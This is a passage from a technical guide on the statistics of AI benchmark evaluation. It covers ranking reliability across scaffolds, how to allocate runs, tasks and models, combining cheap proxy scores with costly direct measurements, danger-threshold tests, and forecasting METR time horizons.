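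They calculated two reliabilities for each leaderboard benchmark. The first is for ranking *systems*, meaning fixed pairs of model and scaffold, so differences between scaffolds count as signal. The second is for ranking the underlying models, so a model's advantage in one particular scaffold counts as error. The last column projects the second reliability to an endless supply of similar tasks:

| Benchmark | Systems | Models | Models, endless tasks |
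|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SciCode | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 50-task version | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| USACO (competitive programming) | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| GAIA | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| AssistantBench (web research) | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Online Mind2Web | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

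The system rankings have reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99, so someone choosing a finished product from these leaderboards can mostly trust the order. The rankings of underlying models are less reliable, at 0.15 to 0.84. No matter how many tasks were added, the largest gain in those reliabilities would be about 0.10, on TAU-bench Airline. Online Mind2Web, which already has 300 tasks, would gain almost nothing.

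The formula explains the ceiling because V(model × task)/n and V(rest)/(n × m) shrink to zero as n grows, leaving V(model)/[V(model) + V(model × scaffold)/m]. GAIA's ceiling is 0.325. If that figure is for a single scaffold, as the other published values suggest, the model × scaffold variance is about twice the lasting variance between models. Using four scaffolds would then raise the ceiling to about 0.66, which adding GAIA questions could not do.

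Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely model rankings from two scaffolds agree on the same tasks. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the estimate was 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard and 0.15 for Online Mind2Web. The 95% interval for Online Mind2Web is wide, from 0.004 to 0.58, because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The general finding that scaffolds limit how reliably models can be ranked is better supported than the estimate for any one benchmark.

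The high reliabilities for systems may be somewhat overstated, because Hardy and colleagues had almost no repeated runs of the same model, scaffold and task. If an overloaded server lowered all of a system's scores on the day of its only run, the bad luck would count as a real weakness of that system. Their formula does account for luck that affects each task separately, which averages out over many tasks.

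The absolute reliabilities were lower on every benchmark and close to zero on several. Hardy and colleagues conclude that the leaderboard's data are too noisy to support any reliable claim about score levels. An evaluator therefore can't rely on these scores to tell whether a model would pass 50% in an unfamiliar scaffold, even where the ranking is good.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found a more extreme ceiling in a test of whether models recognise that they are being evaluated. Researchers compare a model's internal activity on prompts that announce an evaluation with its activity on ordinary prompts, then measure how well the difference separates other examples of the two kinds. Noël tried 36 pairs of prompts on four sizes of one model. With a single pair, the reliability was 0.018. Unlimited examples would raise it only to 0.021, but unlimited prompt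 pairs would raise it to 0.541. The score rose steeply with model size for some pairs and fell steeply for others. Four models give only a very rough estimate of V(model), but reliability again depends on which condition the evaluator varies.

Noël also shows how a mistake in the analysis can overstate reliability. The 36 pairs combined six evaluation prompts with six ordinary ones, so many pairs had a prompt in common. Treating them as 36 independent conditions gave a reliability of 0.629 for the full design, while the correct analysis gave 0.257. An evaluator who combines three scaffolds with four sets of instructions would make the same mistake by treating the 12 combinations as independent tests.

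### Spreading tasks over several benchmarks

If evaluators want to know which model is the better agent in general, rather than on one benchmark, the ranking should also hold on other benchmarks. This adds two terms to the error. The first, V(model × benchmark), is the variance from models being better at some benchmarks than others, and it is divided by the number of benchmarks. The second, V(model × benchmark × scaffold), is the part of this variance that also depends on the scaffold, and it is divided by the number of benchmarks times the number of scaffolds.

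Hardy and colleagues project that a single benchmark has a reliability of about 0.44 for this purpose, and that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks would raise it to 0.75. We can roughly reproduce this from their average estimates of the variances, which are on the log-odds scale, where a 50% chance of success is 0 and a 73% chance is 1:

| Source of variance | Estimate | Divided by |
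|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.61 | (signal) |
| Model × benchmark | 0.27 | benchmarks |
| Model × scaffold | 0.13 | scaffolds |
| Model × benchmark × scaffold | 0.30 | benchmarks × scaffolds |
| Model × task | 0.77 | total tasks |
| Rest | 3.29 | total tasks × scaffolds |

With 1,000 tasks from one benchmark and one scaffold, the last two terms come to 0.004. The error is 0.27 + 0.13 + 0.30 + 0.004, or about 0.70, and the reliability is 0.61/(0.61 + 0.70), or 0.46. Spreading the 1,000 tasks across nine benchmarks divides the two benchmark terms, 0.27 and 0.30, by nine, which lowers the error to 0.20 and raises the reliability to about 0.76.

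The remaining error is mostly the scaffold variance of 0.13. Running 500 tasks in two scaffolds instead of 1,000 tasks in one would keep the number of attempts the same and raise the reliability to about 0.84. This last projection is less certain, because 11 of the 13 scaffolds appeared on only one benchmark. The 95% interval for the scaffold standard deviation runs from 0.05 to 0.61, so the variance could be anywhere from nearly zero to 0.37.

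Running a few tasks from each benchmark also saves money. The whole leaderboard costs more than $47,000 to run at its published prices. Hardy and colleagues project a reliability of about 0.71 from 14 tasks per benchmark, for $8,144. They also drew random subsets of the tasks 500 times and compared the resulting rankings with the full one. With 15 tasks per benchmark, the rank correlation averaged 0.93 and the best model stayed first 83% of the time. With 30 tasks, the figures were 0.98 and 99%. These figures overstate the agreement, because the subset scores come from the same attempts as the full scores.

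The evidence from outside the leaderboard is encouraging but limited. Hardy and colleagues used their variance estimates to calculate each model's general ability, then compared the resulting ranking with four outside benchmarks. Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, averaged 0.79. It averaged 0.46 when models were ranked by a simple average of their leaderboard scores. But the four comparisons had only 6 to 20 models each, and none of the four differences in tau was clearly above zero. Part of the gain probably comes from correcting for missing scores. Only nine models had scores on every leaderboard benchmark, and a simple average favors models with no scores on the hard ones.

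The formula treats all benchmarks as equally informative, which they aren't. Removing CORE-Bench Hard reduced the estimated reliability more than removing any other benchmark. Adding a ninth benchmark on which all the models score about the same would increase the cost but add little reliability.

Breadth is also the wrong goal for an evaluator who cares only about success on one benchmark. The 0.27 from a model's special talent for that benchmark then counts as signal instead of error. The same 1,000 tasks from one benchmark now have a reliability of 0.88/(0.88 + 0.44), or 0.67, instead of 0.46. Eight other benchmarks might still be useful as proxies, but they wouldn't measure success on the target benchmark.

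### New tasks or repeated attempts

An evaluator choosing a set of short tasks as a proxy has to decide whether to try many tasks once or fewer tasks several times. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the answer for a similar problem with prompts and responses. With T attempts in total and M attempts per task, the variance of the average is:

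(M × variance between tasks + variance between attempts) / T

For a fixed total number of attempts, one attempt per task is best, because using more tasks reduces the error from differences between tasks without increasing the error from luck. For example, suppose a model's chance of success varies between tasks with a variance of 0.05, and the luck of each attempt adds 0.20. The average score then has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points with one attempt at each of 100 tasks, compared with 6.7 points with five attempts at each of 20 tasks, which cost the same.

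*Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for altered versions of programming tasks, where one run per version gives the least variance. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) simulates eight ways of dividing a budget in surveys where language models play the respondents. It recommends adding new wordings of the prompt before adding more respondents or repeated answers.

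The rule assumes that new tasks cost nothing and that the evaluator cares about a wider population of tasks. If the evaluator cares only about the target's own 50 tasks and already uses them all, repeating them is the only way to reduce the noise. If each new task takes an expert a week to write, a second attempt at an old one may be a better use of the budget.

Some calculations also need repeats because noise affects them differently. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026), part of the noise in each item's estimate falls with the square of the number of repeats, so doubling the repeats cuts that part to a quarter. Halving the number of items only doubles the variance of the average. The best design therefore balances the number of items against the number of repeats.

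### More models or more runs per model

When checking a proxy, unlike when ranking a fixed group of models, the evaluator can often choose how many models to include. Suppose the evaluator has paid for four runs of proxy B on every model and can afford 36 runs of the target. The expected correlation is 0.57 with three target runs on each of 12 models, as calculated earlier, and 0.42 with one target run on each of 36 models.

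The lower correlation is nevertheless stronger evidence that B is related to the target. To compare the two, we convert each correlation r among N models into a z-statistic:

z = ½ × ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)] × √(N − 3)

If the proxy were unrelated to the target, z would usually be between −1.96 and 1.96. This table compares five ways of spending the 36 runs. The last column is the approximate chance of a statistically significant result at the 5% level:

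| Models | Target runs per model | Expected correlation | Typical z | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 0.65 | 1.3 | 27% |
| 9 | 4 | 0.61 | 1.7 | 41% |
| 12 | 3 | 0.57 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 18 | 2 | 0.52 | 2.2 | 61% |
| 36 | 1 | 0.42 | 2.6 | 73% |

The design with the highest correlation is the least likely to show that the proxy works. For modest correlations, z is roughly r times the square root of the number of models, so z² is proportional to the number of models times the target's reliability. With T target runs in total and K per model, there are T/K models and the reliability is 16/(16 + 36/K). Their product is 16T/(16K + 36), which falls as K grows, so one run per model is best whatever the two variances (here 16 and 36) are.

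Choosing between proxies involves the same trade-off between more models and more runs per model, but it takes far more data. Showing that B is better than A would need about 320 models with three target runs each, or 960 runs in total. With one run each, it would need about 740 models. Neither is realistic, but the second option uses about 220 fewer runs.

Each extra model also needs proxy runs. In this example, the single-run design is still better than the three-run design as long as four runs of B cost less than about 1.4 runs of the target, and most proxies are much cheaper than that.

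The extra models should vary about as much as the ones the evaluator will later compare. When only 12 such models exist, the evaluator has to either run them again or save the money.

Running every model once also leaves the evaluator unable to estimate the run-to-run variance, which is a serious drawback. A compromise is to test 24 models and run 12 of them twice, which also takes 36 runs and gives a typical z of about 2.3. If the estimated run-to-run standard deviation is 6 points, its 95% interval is about 4.3 to 9.9, which is wide but much better than having no estimate. The evaluator should pick the 12 at random, because repeating only the models with surprising scores would make the noise look larger than it is.

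Testing extra models doesn't help an evaluator who needs to rank 12 particular models, because only more data on those 12 can separate them. But the 12 don't all need the same number of runs. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) studies how to use the results so far to choose which model to test next. For example, an evaluator could stop running a model that is clearly last and spend the money on more runs of two that are nearly tied for first.

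### Planning the budget

The evaluator should begin with a small pilot that varies every condition likely to matter. For example, running six models twice in each of two scaffolds takes 24 runs and is enough to estimate V(model), V(model × scaffold) and the run-to-run variance. Without the second run in each scaffold, the evaluator could not distinguish a model's advantage in that scaffold from a lucky run. The conditions worth including depend on the task. Wiedmann and colleagues found their largest interaction between the model and the amount of information in the prompt, so a pilot for their scientific tasks should vary both.

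The pilot would cost about $300 on ScienceAgentBench and $228,000 on PaperBench. For the most expensive targets, it makes more sense to take rough variances from published runs of a similar benchmark and update them as results come in.

After estimating the variances, the evaluator uses the formula to calculate the reliability of each affordable design. A pilot estimates the variances only roughly. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested five models in four scaffolds on four safety benchmarks and estimated a reliability of 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. It projects that eight scaffolds and 12 benchmarks would reach 0.51, but with that much uncertainty the larger study's reliability could be anywhere from very low to very high. *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (2026) cites work by Urbano and colleagues showing that such projections depend heavily on the sample used to make them. It is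 therefore better to repeat the calculation with high and low values for each variance and prefer a design that does reasonably well in all of them. Hardy and colleagues do something similar by calculating every projection thousands of times, each with a different plausible set of variances.

Additional money should usually go toward reducing the largest term in the error. In the invented example with 6 for model × scaffold and 36 for runs, run-to-run noise is by far the largest term after one run. After nine runs in one scaffold, that noise falls to 4, so the scaffold term of 6 is now larger. A run in a new scaffold reduces both terms, so it would always be the better purchase if setting up scaffolds were free.

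In practice, an engineer may need days to make a new scaffold work. *Agentic RAG Evaluation* credits Bodoff and Li with cost-based rules for such choices. For this example, the best number of runs per scaffold is:

√[(cost of setting up a scaffold / cost of running all the models once) × (run-to-run variance / model × scaffold variance)]

If setting up a scaffold costs 1.5 times as much as running all the models once, the number of runs in each scaffold is √(1.5 × 6) = 3. The budget then determines the number of scaffolds.

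The evaluator should stop when further results are unlikely to change the decision. Stanford AIMS Lab uses the same test to decide which sources of variance to include in the analysis. A source that doesn't change the ranking isn't worth including, even if it is statistically significant, but one that lowers the reliability from 0.9 to 0.6 clearly is. If one product leads another by 12 points with a standard error of 2, more runs would only make the lead more precise. An evaluator who needs 740 runs to separate A from B but can afford only 40 should pick the cheaper proxy now. An evaluator who checks for significance after every batch will eventually find it by chance, so they should fix the number of checks, and a stricter threshold for each, before the first run.

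## Combining a proxy with a few direct measurements

An evaluator who has chosen proxy B can still run the target evaluation occasionally. A new model would then have a target score predicted from B and one or two direct scores. A well-chosen weighted average of these is usually more accurate than the prediction or the direct scores alone.

### Averaging a prediction and a direct score

Suppose four runs of B predict that a new model's true target score is 54%, and one direct run gives 44%. The simple average, 49%, gives both numbers equal weight even though their variances differ. The direct run has a variance of 36. The prediction has a variance of about 6.75, because the four-run average of B leaves about 42% of the between-model variance of 16 unexplained (1 − 0.85² × 0.80).

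If the errors in the two numbers are unrelated, giving weight w to the direct score and 1 − w to the prediction produces an average with a variance of w² × 36 + (1 − w)² × 6.75. This is smallest when:

w = prediction variance / (prediction variance + direct variance) = 6.75/42.75 ≈ 0.16

Each number's weight is then proportional to its *precision*, which is 1 divided by its variance. The precision of the average is the sum of the two precisions, 1/6.75 + 1/36, or 0.176, so its variance is about 5.7 and its standard deviation is about 2.4 points, compared with 6 for the direct run alone. The combined estimate is 0.84 × 54 + 0.16 × 44, or 52.4%. With three direct runs, the direct variance falls to 12, the direct average's weight rises to 36%, and the combined variance is about 4.3.

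Some of this improvement comes from knowing the average score of similar models. An evaluator can pull a noisy direct run towards that average without using a proxy, which reduces the standard deviation from 6 to 3.3. Adding B reduces it to 2.4. Four runs of B gave about as much information as three direct runs, so combining them with one direct run is equivalent to about four direct runs. At PaperBench's price, avoiding the other three saves about $28,500 per model, minus the cost of running B.

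The direct and proxy scores should again come from separate runs, because averaging doesn't cancel shared error.

### When the line comes from 12 models

These figures hold only if the evaluator knows the line that turns B's scores into target scores. In practice, the evaluator has to fit it. With 12 calibration models, four runs of B and three runs of the target on each, errors in the fitted line raise the average prediction variance from 6.75 to about 10.6. The variance is about 8.5 for a model with an average score on B and about 17 for one that is two standard deviations above average, as the newest models often are. With only one target run per calibration model, the average variance would be about 15.5, barely below the 16 that would result from knowing the models' true average and predicting it every time.

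This table compares the two cases, with standard deviations in percentage points:

| Direct runs | Direct average alone | Combined, line known | Weight on direct | Combined, line from 12 models | Weight on direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 2.4 | 16% | 2.9 | 23% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 36% | 2.4 | 47% |
| 10 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 65% | 1.6 | 75% |

Using a weight of 16% instead of the optimal 23% hardly matters, since it raises the combined variance only from 8.2 to 8.4. Reporting a standard deviation of 2.4 when it is really 2.9 is a bigger mistake.

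The evaluator also has to estimate the prediction variance by measuring how far the calibration models scatter around the line and subtracting the target noise. With 12 models, the 95% interval for a true value of 6.75 typically runs from 0 to about 46. A cautious evaluator could use the between-model variance of 16 instead, as if B were useless. One direct run would then get a weight of 31%, and the combined variance would still be only about 8.5.

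Survey statisticians have used this kind of average since 1979, when Fay and Herriot published a method for estimating averages in places with few respondents. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) apply it to language models in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*. They point out that the weight on the direct score approaches 1 as data accumulate, so the combined estimate converges to the true value even if the line is wrong, though a wrong line adds the most error when there is little data.

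### Correcting cheap scores task by task

An evaluator can also combine proxy and direct scores for a single model. The evaluator scores every task with the proxy, scores a random few directly as well, and uses those few to correct the proxy average. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed this method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for scientists with many machine-learning predictions and few real measurements. For estimating an average, it is the same as an older method from survey statistics.

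Suppose an agent has attempted 500 tasks, and a cheap automated grader passes 60% of the attempts. Experts then grade 50 attempts chosen at random. They pass 26 of them (52%), while the cheap grader passes 31 (62%). The cheap grader is 10 points too generous on these 50, so the corrected score is 60 − 10, or 50%. In general:

corrected score = average cheap score on all tasks + average of (costly score − cheap score) on the sampled tasks

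If only the N tasks matter and n of them have direct scores, the variance of the corrected score is the variance of the differences between direct and proxy scores, divided by n and multiplied by (1 − n/N). If the tasks are a sample from a wider population, the proxy average also has sampling error, so the original paper adds the variance of the proxy scores divided by N.

In the example, suppose the experts fail six attempts that the cheap grader passed and pass one that it failed. The differences between the two graders' results then have a variance of 0.13, compared with 0.25 for the experts' grades. The standard error is 4.8 points, compared with 6.7 from the 50 expert grades alone. Reaching 4.8 points with expert grades alone would take about 88 grades. This standard error covers only the uncertainty about one set of attempts, and a new run of the agent would still give a different score.

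The correction comes from the new model's own results, so it needs no calibration models and is right on average even for a model that is unusually good or bad at the target. But the corrected estimate can be less precise than one that ignores the proxy scores, because subtracting them adds their variation. If proxy and target scores vary equally across tasks, the method improves precision only when their correlation is above 0.5.

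Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve most of this problem by deciding from the data how much to use the cheap scores:

tuned score = average costly score on the sampled tasks + λ × (average cheap score on all tasks − average cheap score on the sampled tasks)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the proxy scores. When proxy scores are plentiful, the best λ is the slope of a line that predicts direct scores from proxy scores. The slope here is about 0.75, so the estimate is 52 + 0.75 × (60 − 62), or 50.5%.

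The *PPI++* paper claims that its intervals "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data", but the proof is for large samples. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) analyzed small samples in *No Free Lunch*. The method uses the same few costly scores to estimate both the average and λ, and errors in λ add variance. With normally distributed scores and unlimited cheap scores, the method helps only if the correlation between cheap and costly scores is above 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of costly scores. This threshold is 0.24 for 20 costly scores and 0.14 for 50. With 20 costly scores, a useless cheap score adds only about 5% to the variance.

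The intervals are a more serious problem. In a test on protein data with 20 direct measurements and a correlation of 0.81, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true average only 87% of the time. Mani and colleagues fix this by estimating λ on one half of the direct measurements, applying it to the other half, then swapping the halves and averaging the results. Splitting raises the minimum correlation needed with 20 direct measurements to 0.35.

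### Using both methods together

Kawano and colleagues tested these methods on phi-4, a Microsoft language model, using 9,324 questions of 34 types. They pretended to know its results on only a tenth of the questions, about 27 per type, and estimated its accuracy on each type. They repeated this 100 times and compared the estimates with the full results. The cheap scores were either one earlier model's answers to the same questions or the share of earlier models that had answered correctly. The table gives the typical error in percentage points, with the cheap score's correlation with phi-4's results in brackets:

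| Method | Mathematics model (0.31) | Small general model (0.33) | Share of earlier models (0.61) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct scores only | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Corrected, λ = 1 | 10.6 | 10.5 | 7.4 |
| Corrected, λ tuned | 8.0 | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| Tuned, then averaged with a prediction | 7.5 | 7.1 | 6.1 |

The last row applies precision weighting to question types instead of models. A line fitted across the 34 types predicts accuracy from the average cheap score, and the method averages this prediction with the tuned score. Most of the gain came from the information in the cheap score. Kawano and colleagues also tried pulling each direct score towards a common average instead, which barely improved it.

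The two earlier models predicted phi-4's answers to single questions about equally well, but the general model's average for each type was more useful. An evaluator should therefore check a proxy score at the same level at which it will enter the average.

The 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 93% to 95% of the time. These figures are averages over all question types, so coverage could be worse for unusual ones. The study also held phi-4's recorded answers fixed, so the study's errors don't include run-to-run noise.

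The share of earlier models that solved a task is a useful cheap score when running the agent is expensive but grading is not. An evaluator can look it up for every task before running the new agent. It contains no information about the new agent's ability, but it shows whether the sampled tasks were easier or harder than the rest.

### Choosing the tasks for costly scoring

The correction relies on random sampling. If the evaluator picks tasks that are quick to run, the proxy grader's errors on those tasks may differ from its errors on the others. Kawano and colleagues tried a biased sample of users' ratings of chatbot responses, in which rejected responses were about twice as likely to be included. Adding more ratings narrowed the intervals around the wrong estimate of satisfaction without correcting it.

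In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) argue that some bias is worth accepting when direct measurements are very scarce. Their method estimates how closely a language model's grades agree with human grades. It draws 20 random subsets of items, picks the one where the model's agreement with other language models is closest to its agreement with them on the full set, and has humans grade that subset. This lowered the average error by 18.7% compared with using a single random subset. The method departs only modestly from random sampling, but it aims for a better single estimate and doesn't provide a valid interval.

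### How many costly scores to buy

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the best share of tasks to score by the costly method for a given budget:

share = √[(cheap price / costly price) × error / (variance of costly scores − error)]

Here, error is the average squared difference between cheap and costly scores. For pass-fail grades, that is the share of tasks on which the two disagree. Suppose half the attempts pass by the costly method, so that its grades have a variance of 0.25. The formula then gives:

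| Disagreement | Cheap price / costly price | Share to score by the costly method | Cost for the same precision, compared with costly scores only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1/100 | 5% | 29% |
| 14% | 1/100 | 11% | 66% |
| 14% | 1/10 | 36% | 92% |
| 25% | 1/100 | 100% | 100% |

Suppose a cheap grade from the grader in the earlier example costs 1/100 as much as an expert grade. A budget that would cover 100 expert grades is then best spent on cheap grades for about 814 attempts and expert grades for 92 of those attempts. If the cheap and expert grades disagreed on 25% of attempts, the evaluator should buy only expert grades. Cheap grades stop being useful once their error reaches the variance of the expert grades times expert price / (expert price + cheap price).

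If the evaluator can tell where the proxy grader is likely to be wrong, it is better to check those tasks more often. The best probability of checking a task is proportional to the square root of the grader's expected squared error on that task, up to a cut-off above which the evaluator checks every task. Dividing each observed error by the probability of checking that task keeps the estimate unbiased.

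Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this on comparisons between GPT-4's and Claude 2.1's answers. To estimate GPT-4's win rate with a typical error of 5 points, their method needed about 40% of the budget that costly scores alone would require. But each costly score was the majority vote of ten judgments by another language model, so the result doesn't show how much the method would save on human grading. They had also used comparisons between other models to set the sampling probabilities.

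Without such data, they scored the first 200 examples by the costly method to estimate the probabilities, then combined that sample with the later results, weighting each by its precision. The gains were smaller but consistent. On a dataset with human grades, choosing tasks by expected error was only slightly better than checking a fixed share at random.

The formula assumes an almost endless supply of tasks that are cheap to score. A benchmark with 20 tasks can't provide 814 attempts at different tasks, and if each attempt requires a full agent run, collecting the proxy scores is also expensive. The method is most useful for benchmarks with many tasks and expensive grading.

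### Blending a proxy with the final metric

Netflix faces a similar choice in its online experiments. In *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, Chou (2026) considers experiments that measure both clicks, a precise proxy, and plays, a noisier outcome that matters more. The method takes a weighted average of the two measured effects and launches a change if that average is significantly above zero. The weights are chosen to maximise the expected gain in plays from the changes that Netflix launches.

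The best weights depend on the size of the experiment. Chou estimated them from 15 experiments with 50 variants. With fewer than about 2 million users in each group, all the weight goes on clicks. At the typical size of 5 million, 52% goes on clicks and 48% on plays, and at 25 million about 90% goes on plays. More data make the direct measurement less noisy, which is also why the direct runs in the invented example gain weight.

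Chou's weights penalise noise more heavily than precision weighting does, because a launch requires a statistically significant result. At a one-sided significance level of 5%, noise counts about 3.7 times as much. The extra penalty is unsuitable for an evaluator who wants the most accurate score.

In the simulations, a rule that uses only clicks launches a larger share of the changes with no effect on plays as experiments grow. This happens because some of those changes do affect clicks, and larger experiments detect it. The blended rule launches fewer of them, and its error rate falls towards the intended 5%. It also had the highest expected gain at every experiment size in the Netflix data, but Chou calculated those gains from the fitted model, not from the results of later launches.

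### Unusual models and danger thresholds

Averaging moves every model's score towards the proxy's prediction, even when that prediction is wrong. Suppose a capability becomes dangerous at 50% on the target. A new model's true score is 54%, but B predicts 46%, perhaps because the developer trained the model on tasks like the target's. If three direct runs average 54%, the combined score is 0.64 × 46 + 0.36 × 54, or 48.9%. The evaluator would report a score below the threshold, although the direct runs averaged above it.

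If the line's errors were normally distributed, B would underestimate only about 1 in 1,000 models by 8 points or more. That estimate gives little assurance for a safety decision, because developers keep changing how they train models, and results from 12 older models are poor evidence about models trained with a new method.

The evaluator should therefore report the direct score, the prediction and the combined score separately, and test whether the first two disagree. For an ordinary model, the difference between a three-run average and the prediction has a standard deviation of √(6.75 + 12), or 4.3 points. The 8-point gap is 1.85 standard deviations, just below the usual cut-off of 1.96.

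This test often misses a real disagreement. It would detect an underestimate of 8 points about 21% of the time with one direct run, 44% with three and 81% with ten. For a dangerous capability, it makes sense to lower the cut-off to 1.28 and flag only direct scores above the prediction. With three runs, this would catch the model about 76% of the time, while flagging 10% of ordinary models for more direct runs. Even when the test finds no disagreement, a low prediction isn't a good reason to dismiss a direct score above the threshold.

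When a language model's grades are in doubt, the evaluator can account for grading errors in the threshold test. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a small set of answers with trusted grades to estimate how often the grader wrongly passes or fails an answer. It then uses those rates in a test that limits the chance of wrongly rejecting the starting assumption. For a danger threshold, that assumption should be that the model being evaluated has crossed it, so that the test limits the chance of wrongly concluding that the model is below the threshold.

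## Testing the chosen proxy against new direct measurements

An evaluator chooses a proxy and fits its formula using models whose target scores are already known. Cross-validation, such as PACE's 14 leave-one-out predictions, holds out some of those known scores and predicts them. A stricter test is to predict the scores of models that nobody has yet run on the target, and then run them.

### Freezing the prediction

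Before running the new models, the evaluator fixes the proxy's tasks, scaffold, grader, number of runs and formula. The evaluator does the same for the target, including the rules for failed runs and cheating, then publishes a dated prediction with an interval for each new model. Otherwise, the evaluator could easily make a small, seemingly sensible change after seeing the results, and the test would no longer apply to the original proxy.

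The prediction interval has to be for the quantity the evaluator will measure. Suppose a line fitted to 12 calibration models predicts a true target score of 54% from four runs of B. The average prediction variance in that case was 10.6, which gives a 95% interval of 54 ± 6.4 for the true score. But the evaluator will measure the average of three direct runs, and the noise in that average adds 12 to the variance. The interval for the average is therefore 54 ± 1.96 × √(10.6 + 12), or about 45% to 63%.

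Using the narrower interval would make a sound proxy look bad. A three-run average would fall outside that interval 18% of the time instead of 5%, and a single run would do so 35% of the time.

### Comparing the misses with noise

Noise in the runs would make even a perfect prediction differ from a three-run average, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, or a variance of about 12. To estimate the proxy's own error, the evaluator averages the squared prediction errors over the new models and subtracts this variance. If the average for eight new models is 30, the proxy's own squared error is about 30 − 12 = 18. That is worse than the 10.6 the evaluator expected, and slightly worse than the 16 from always guessing the average.

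Rejecting B on this evidence would be a mistake. With eight models, a proxy that works exactly as expected will have an average squared error anywhere from about 6 to 50. A test would need about 22 new models to have an 80% chance of showing that B's predictions correlate with the new results at all.

A small test is much better at catching an error that affects all the new models in the same way. If the new models score about as well on B as the old ones did, the average of eight prediction errors has a standard deviation of about 2 points. The test would then detect a shared overestimate of 8 points about 97% of the time, and one of 4 points about half the time. The evaluator can also count how many results fall outside their 95% intervals. Two or more of the eight would fall outside by chance about 6% of the time.

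The repeated runs also give a new estimate of the target's noise, which may have changed since calibration. Three runs of eight models would cost $228,000 at PaperBench's price, so most evaluators will have to build up the test gradually from measurements of new models they make for other reasons.

### Predicting METR's time horizon

METR's *time horizon* has become a popular target for this kind of prediction. It is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in 50% of attempts. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, says that an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks and that METR skips some models. In August 2026, the page still listed no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

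METR first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. An AI agent then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its success rate:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability, which is one half when t equals h.

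Running this is expensive, but most new models come with scores on ordinary benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects such scores, combines them into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Each model has one capability value, and each benchmark has one difficulty and one slope. A model scores 50% on a benchmark when the benchmark's difficulty equals the model's capability. The fitting procedure finds the values that best reproduce all the known scores. We can still compare two models that never took the same benchmark, because other models' scores connect their benchmarks.

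To fix the scale, Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 had 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. Epoch AI's public version rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and it requires at least four benchmark scores per model.

Ho and colleagues fitted the index to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They then fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the METR horizon, using a random 60% of the models that had one and keeping the other 40% for validation. The R-squared was 0.85. For GPT-5, their formula gives a horizon of about three hours, compared with METR's 2 hours 17 minutes.

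Ho and colleagues imply that only about 26 models overlap, so the validation set had around ten. If the 0.85 comes from those ten, its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.96. Individual benchmarks shared even fewer models with METR. FrontierMath reached 0.97 with around ten, but Ho and colleagues suspect that this is due to the small number of models. Of the 38 benchmarks, 20 had fewer than five models in common with METR, and the median for the other 18 was 0.62. SWE-bench Verified has tasks that look much like METR's, but its R-squared was negative, meaning that it predicted horizons worse than guessing the average.

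A random split is also easier than a real forecast, because each held-out model has both older and newer models in the data used for the fit. The next model to come out usually falls outside the range of that data, and small errors in the index then matter a lot. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon, so a one-point error changes the prediction by about 15%. Epoch AI describes a model with an overall index of 155 that performs like a 160 model in mathematics. Using 160 instead of 155 would double the predicted horizon.

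### The February 2026 forecasts

In February 2026, an independent forecaster tried to predict the horizons of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex before METR published them. The forecaster added four newer benchmarks to the index, refitted it, and fitted a line through eight models with known horizons. Codex had scores on three of the index's benchmarks and Opus on four, but only one benchmark had scores for both.

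The line put Codex close to the 8.7 hours that the forecaster's readers expected, and Opus much higher. The prediction for Opus was high largely because it scored well on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. The forecaster suspected that both developers had published their most flattering results, and instead guessed 8.7 hours for Opus and 8.25 for Codex. The adjustment was reasonable, but it meant METR's results would test the forecaster's judgement more than the index.

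Then Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with scores on many benchmarks. Those scores made ARC-AGI-2 look easier than before and SWE-Bench Pro, where Codex had a score, look harder. The refitted index put Codex slightly ahead of Opus, although neither model had new test results. Epoch AI warns that its own values can shift this way because it fits all the data together. Freezing such a proxy therefore means saving the fitted difficulties and slopes as well as the horizon formula.

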